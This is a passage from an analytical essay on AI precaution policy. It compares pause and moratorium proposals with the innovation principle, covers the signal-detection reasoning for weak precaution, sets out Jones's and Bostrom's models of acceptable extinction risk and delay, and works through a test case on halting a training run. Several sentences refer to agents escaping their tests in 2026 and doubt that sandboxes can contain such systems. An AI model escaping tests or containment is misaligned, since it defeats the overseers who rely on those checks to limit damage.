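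| Text | Limited to catastrophe? | Would the remedy pass Steel's consistency test? | Are lost benefits recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | No, it also mentions propaganda and lost jobs | Probably, because the pause is short | Mostly, after six months |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium, 2023 | Yes | No, if enforcement risks nuclear war | Only if it ends |
| Zero Trust framework, 2023 | No, it covers discrimination too | Yes for ordinary products | Yes, but so are many of the harms |
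| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | It limits the technology, not the harm | Depends on enforcement, which it leaves open | Only if scientists and the public agree |
| MIRI's treaty, 2025 | Yes | Disputed, because of the power it creates | Perhaps after decades |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | It limits the technology, not the harm | Depends on how other countries respond | Not without a new law |

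None of these replies fits the red lines in the Global Call's FAQ well. Drafters can apply Steel's tests when deciding where to draw a line, but an official who enforces that line "under any circumstances" can't apply them again when enforcement has a bad result in a particular case.

### Permission by default

Castro and McLaughlin argue for the opposite presumption, which they call the "innovation principle". They hold that most new technologies are beneficial and their risks are modest and reversible, so governments should generally allow them and deal with specific problems as they appear. They object to requiring approval in advance, which they call "Mother may I?" regulation. One of their examples is San Francisco, where fees for a single delivery robot exceeded $1,400 and a permit lasted 180 days.

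This is sensible advice about delivery robots, since a city can see what they do and remove them. But Castro and McLaughlin accept the precautionary principle for nuclear power, because a mistake there "can be catastrophic". They don't extend this exception to AI because they consider warnings about superintelligence nonsense, and they quote an entrepreneur who compared the danger to accidentally building a space station from Lego. Such a catastrophe became much harder to dismiss as absurd in 2026, when agents escaped their tests, though the escapes don't prove that one is coming. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could be as dangerous as a reactor can extend ITIF's exception to AI and apply strong precaution there too.

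The US administration rejected strong precaution in 2026, but not on the grounds that the danger is absurd. It ruled out compulsory licensing and saw no reason for a pause, but its accord with six AI companies includes safeguards against unproven harms. The administration therefore accepts a middle form of precaution, as long as it is voluntary.

Kim Kaivanto, an economist, argued in 2025 that caution and innovation conflict only in their strong forms. Weak precaution lets a government act before the science is certain if the measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A weak innovation principle requires the government to count the benefits that a measure would delay. Both involve comparing how bad it would be to stop something harmless with how bad it would be to allow something harmful. The strong forms conflict because each treats one value as absolute. Kaivanto describes Castro and McLaughlin's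 innovation principle as a mirror image of the most extreme precaution.

He uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from unreliable evidence, to work out when a government should act without waiting. It should stop a system now if wrongly allowing it would be far worse than wrongly stopping it, and permit it now if the reverse is true. If neither error is far worse than the other, the government should watch and test, for example in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of limited size and length. The better the evidence can distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones, the larger the difference between the two errors must be to justify acting without more evidence. A sandbox is of little use for a system that might escape from it, because the trial would then no longer limit the damage.

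### When delay pays

Jones and Bostrom have tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In Jones's simplest model, society runs an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Running the AI is therefore worthwhile as long as six times the annual risk is less than the growth rate, so the break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year.

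Jones calculates how long society should run the AI under two annual extinction risks, both "completely made up" by Jones's own account. If the risk is 2 percent, society should stop at once. If it is 1 percent, the answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If it loses value faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

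In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. If extra consumption loses value at the faster rate, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1 percent, because more money adds little to the life of someone already very rich. But if growth rose to 10 percent and AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would be 29 percent. Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way, and Jones can compare them directly with lives lost to extinction.

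These figures concern whether to use the technology at all. They don't show that a halt is a mistake, because Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that a pause is optimal in some cases.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what safety is worth if development continues. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Even allowing that much of the money might achieve little, and giving no weight to future generations, he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios. The exceptions mostly combine a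 low risk with ineffective safety work. A halt is one way to reduce the risk, so these figures give a rough idea of what it could reasonably cost.

Bostrom argues for less delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could extend that to 1,400 by ending ageing. Building it at once then increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption and would fall to 33 percent if people gained only 20 extra years.

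When he assumes that safety improves over time, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually for a few years at most. An early launch is better if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can study the finished system. This is nearly the reverse of the Statement on Superintelligence, which would stop people from building the system. His recommendation assumes that developers can contain a finished system while it is being studied, which the escapes of 2026 give reason to doubt.

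Bostrom's timing models also appear to exaggerate the harm of a short delay. In them, one person in 40 dies each year, which would be 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion. By his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the true number is less than a third of that.

The calculation covers only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for other work, and he warns in the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

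### The test case

In the test case, reviewers put the chance of losing control of a planned model at 0.1 to 10 percent. Suppose a one-year halt would give researchers time to cut that chance in half, and that losing control would kill all 8 billion people. The halt is worth its cost when

(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss) > (cost of delay).

The break-even fall in probability is the cost divided by the loss. The table covers two cases, one in which the model would have prevented 1 percent of the year's deaths and one in which it would have prevented all of them.

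| | Modest benefits | Enormous benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused by the delay | 620,000 | 62 million |
| Break-even fall in probability | 0.008 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| If the risk falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent | Halt pays | Halt doesn't pay |
| If the risk falls from 10 to 5 percent | Halt pays | Halt pays |

Adding an economic loss changes little. If the delay also cost 1 percent of world output, about $1.2 trillion, that would equal another 120,000 lives at $10 million each. The break-even figure in the first column would still be below 0.01 percentage points. Counting future generations would make both break-even figures far lower.

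A strong rule with a 1 percent limit does not account for any of this. It stops a run above the limit whether the delay causes 620,000 deaths or 62 million. It can also be too lenient. If everyone agreed that the risk was 0.5 percent, the rule would let training start, even though a one-year delay that halved the risk would prevent 20 million expected deaths and cause 620,000 under the modest assumption.

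The rule also applies whether or not waiting helps. If researchers learn nothing during the halt, the probability doesn't fall, and people only gain another year before taking the same gamble.

A weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the numbers. Losing control might not kill everyone. If it did so only one time in ten, the halt would no longer be justified on the most optimistic reviewers' estimates in the first column or the most pessimistic reviewers' estimates in the second. Averaging the reviewers' estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 10 percent is about 5 percent, and halving a risk that large justifies the halt even with enormous benefits. The geometric average, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, is 1 percent, and halving that risk isn't enough to justify the halt if the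 benefits are enormous.

Some people would respond by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein grants that this can be reasonable when probabilities are unknown, but objects that it diverts resources to whichever dangers are least understood, and that gathering information is often better. This rule may not settle the choice here, because extinction is the worst outcome both of training the model and of halting while a careless rival builds it.

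The regulator still has to decide whether the run may start. Under strong precaution, it waits until the evidence improves, while under Castro and McLaughlin's principle it allows the run. Waiting is easier to defend if the halt also applies to the rivals and researchers use the year to find out which reviewers are right.
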